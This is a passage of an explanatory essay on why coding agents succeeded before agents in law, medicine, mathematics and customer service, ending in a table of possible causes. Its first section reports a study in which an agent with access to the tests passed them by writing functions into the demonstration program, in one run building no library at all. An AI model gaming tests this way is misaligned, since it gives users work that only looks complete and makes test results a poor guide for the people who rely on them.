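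An agent can also miss the purpose of a task without exploiting any fault in the tests. In *Building to the Test*, Microsoft researchers Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub Copilot's command-line agent to rebuild a data table as a library, a set of parts that other programs can reuse. They ran the task 18 times with two models and scored each result on 222 tests. The tests had to run on a small demonstration program, because a table does nothing until a program displays it.

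Without access to the tests, the agent built real but incomplete libraries, which passed 148 to 189 of them. In the eleven runs where the agent used the tests while working, it passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those runs, it wrote at least some of the table's functions directly into the demonstration program, where no other program could reuse them. In one of the seven, it built no library. The instructions in some runs described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal", but this did not always prevent the problem.

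This is a small study of one task. It examines agents in use, so it does not show that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour. But it helps explain why maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed SWE-bench's tests. Software gives developers checks that are easy to run and right often enough to learn from, though far from complete.

### Mathematics and customer service

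Mathematics is easier to check than software, because a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one. *SWE-RM* (2025) notes that the tests for software tasks often come from automated collections that nobody has checked. Models also improved quickly at mathematics, and Wei and colleagues observe that much of the early work on reinforcement learning focused on it. But few companies pay for solved mathematics problems, so checkable results can lead to a capable model without creating a large business.

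Companies spend heavily on customer service, but a program can check only part of the result. It can confirm that a refund went to the right account, but it cannot easily tell whether the customer was entitled to the refund or was satisfied. Customer-service agents still became a substantial business, not far behind coding agents, so commercial success does not require complete checking. Companies such as Sierra partly compensated for the difficulty of checking by limiting what the agent could do.

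Developers can also apply the same training to this kind of work. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) describes a system that trains agents to fix bugs, research questions on the web, and carry out everyday instructions such as placing an order or updating a customer record. Each of Ritchie and colleagues' office tasks came with a program that checked the finished files and records. Whether work can be checked therefore depends partly on whether people have built the checks, and software had an advantage because programmers had already built many for their own use.

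### Law and medicine

Law and medicine are large, well-paid fields, but their results are hard to check. A flaw in a contract may not surface until a dispute years later, and two competent lawyers may disagree about whether the contract is sound. A patient's outcome does not reliably show whether the treatment was right. Exam questions in both fields have known answers, but passing an exam does not show that a model can handle a case.

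Training by trial and error is also much harder in fields such as medicine and law. Golubev and colleagues could restore a software project to the same state ten times and let the model try a different fix each time. A doctor cannot try ten treatments on the same patient from the same starting point, and a lawyer cannot argue the same case ten times. Developers can simulate patients and courts, but the model also learns the simulation's errors.

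Regulation is a second explanation for the delay. Doctors and lawyers generally need a licence and can face personal consequences for serious errors, while most programmers need no licence. These rules make it difficult to sell an agent that treats patients or represents clients by itself. But regulation cannot explain the whole gap. It is less of an obstacle to selling an agent to a licensed lawyer who checks its work, and mathematicians and most customer-service workers need no licence, yet their fields did not come first.

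### Public code, text and commands

Wei and colleagues collected 4.6 million code repositories and 24 million merged pull requests from GitHub. Pull requests are especially useful because they often link a problem to the old code, the accepted solution and the tests. The quantity of data alone does not explain software's lead well, because courts and medical journals also publish a great deal.

The Qwen Team uses an automated process to turn past fixes from public software projects into training tasks. The process separates each fix from its tests, restores the project to its earlier state, and confirms that the tests fail before the fix and pass after it. Law has no comparable public supply of past work. A published judgment gives the court's answer, but the client's original question, the lawyer's drafts and the advice usually remain private.

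Programmers also do most of their work through text and commands, so an agent needs few special tools. In *MCP-Universe RL*, the bug-fixing agent has only a command line. The research agent needs separate services to search the web and read pages, and the agent for everyday instructions needs the tools of each application it uses. Lawyers and customer-service staff also work largely in text, but much of it is in systems that an agent cannot use without a special connection. Some work, such as a doctor's examination of a patient, cannot be done through text and commands.

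### Undoing mistakes and reviewing work

Version control keeps earlier copies of the code, so a team can reject or undo an agent's change. This makes delegation safer, but by itself it does not explain much about why software engineering came first. Modern word processors also keep earlier versions, yet agents that write documents were not the first to succeed commercially. Trading algorithms make trades that are hard to reverse, and firms profited from them long before coding agents existed. Version control also does not protect a live database, as PocketOS and others discovered.

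Programmers were also used to reviewing colleagues' pull requests and could review an agent's work the same way, which probably made adoption easier. But senior lawyers check junior lawyers' drafts and academics review one another's papers, and agents in those fields still lagged.

### Wages and builders who use their own product

High wages make even a small saving of time worth paying for. If an agent's work costs $10, it breaks even by saving six minutes for someone who costs $100 an hour, but must save half an hour for someone who costs $20. However, doctors and lawyers are expensive too, and customer-service agents succeeded in a field where wages are usually low. A company can save as much by automating many cheap conversations as by saving time for a few expensive specialists.

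The engineers who build a coding agent can use it the same day and notice its flaws. Claude Code began as one engineer's experiment at Anthropic. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company tests its model on a private benchmark of tasks from its engineers' own sessions, which it built because public benchmark scores often tracked real usefulness only loosely. The typical task in Cursor's benchmark changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks, and has a much shorter and vaguer description.

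Engineers who build coding agents can use the agents in their own work and judge the results themselves, which probably helped these agents improve faster. A company that makes legal agents can hire lawyers to test them, but its engineers cannot judge the results as easily. Customer-service agents succeeded despite the same disadvantage.

### Did the laboratories choose coding for their own sake?

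A rival explanation is that software engineering came first more because of the laboratories' interests than because of the nature of the work. Building an AI model takes a lot of programming, so a good coding agent helps its maker build the next model. Laboratories would then have a reason to put coding first even if customers in another field would pay as much.

The companies that build coding agents benefit from them. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on their own agents, and Johnston and colleagues note that many workflows at OpenAI are close to the systems it is developing. Cursor checked Composer 2's training partly by measuring how well the model predicted the company's own code.

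All of this shows how the companies used their agents, which is weaker evidence about why they built them. OpenAI's researchers say they chose software because it is useful, economically important and easy to check. Golubev and colleagues, at the cloud company Nebius, similarly call software an ideal field for reinforcement learning because actions have visible effects and checkable outcomes. Neither group lists faster AI research as a reason, although a company may have motives it does not publish.

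The early history also suggests that the laboratories' research needs were not the main reason software engineering came first. Copilot, Cursor and Devin came from GitHub and two start-ups that hoped to sell to programmers. None of these companies was developing a leading general model of its own when it launched its product. Laboratories also trained models heavily on mathematics, but no comparable business followed, which shows that their effort alone does not create a market.

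But supply probably widened software's lead. Ritchie and colleagues produced a measurable gain with only 363 well-made office tasks, so office agents might have improved sooner if developers had put more effort into them. The two explanations also reinforce each other. Ready-made tests and public code made coding agents cheaper to train, and the laboratories had an extra reason to fund them because they could use the agents themselves.

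The most convincing explanation is that software had a large market and its output was easy to check. Mathematics lacked a large market, and work in law and medicine was harder to check. Customer service came closest to software, with a large market and some work that was easy to check. The other features probably made coding agents easier to build, sell or trust, but five fields are too few to separate the effects of ten possible causes. The entries below are judgements about each field as a whole, not measurements.

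| Possible cause | Software | Mathematics | Law | Medicine | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs can check the results | Mostly | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Partly |
| Large market | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Work happens in text and commands | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Public problems with matching solutions | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Rarely |
| Mistakes are easy to undo | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Rarely | Partly |
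| Existing habit of review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| High wages | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Few licensing rules | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mostly |
| Builders are their own first users | Yes | Partly | No | No | Rarely |
| Speeds up the laboratories' own research | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
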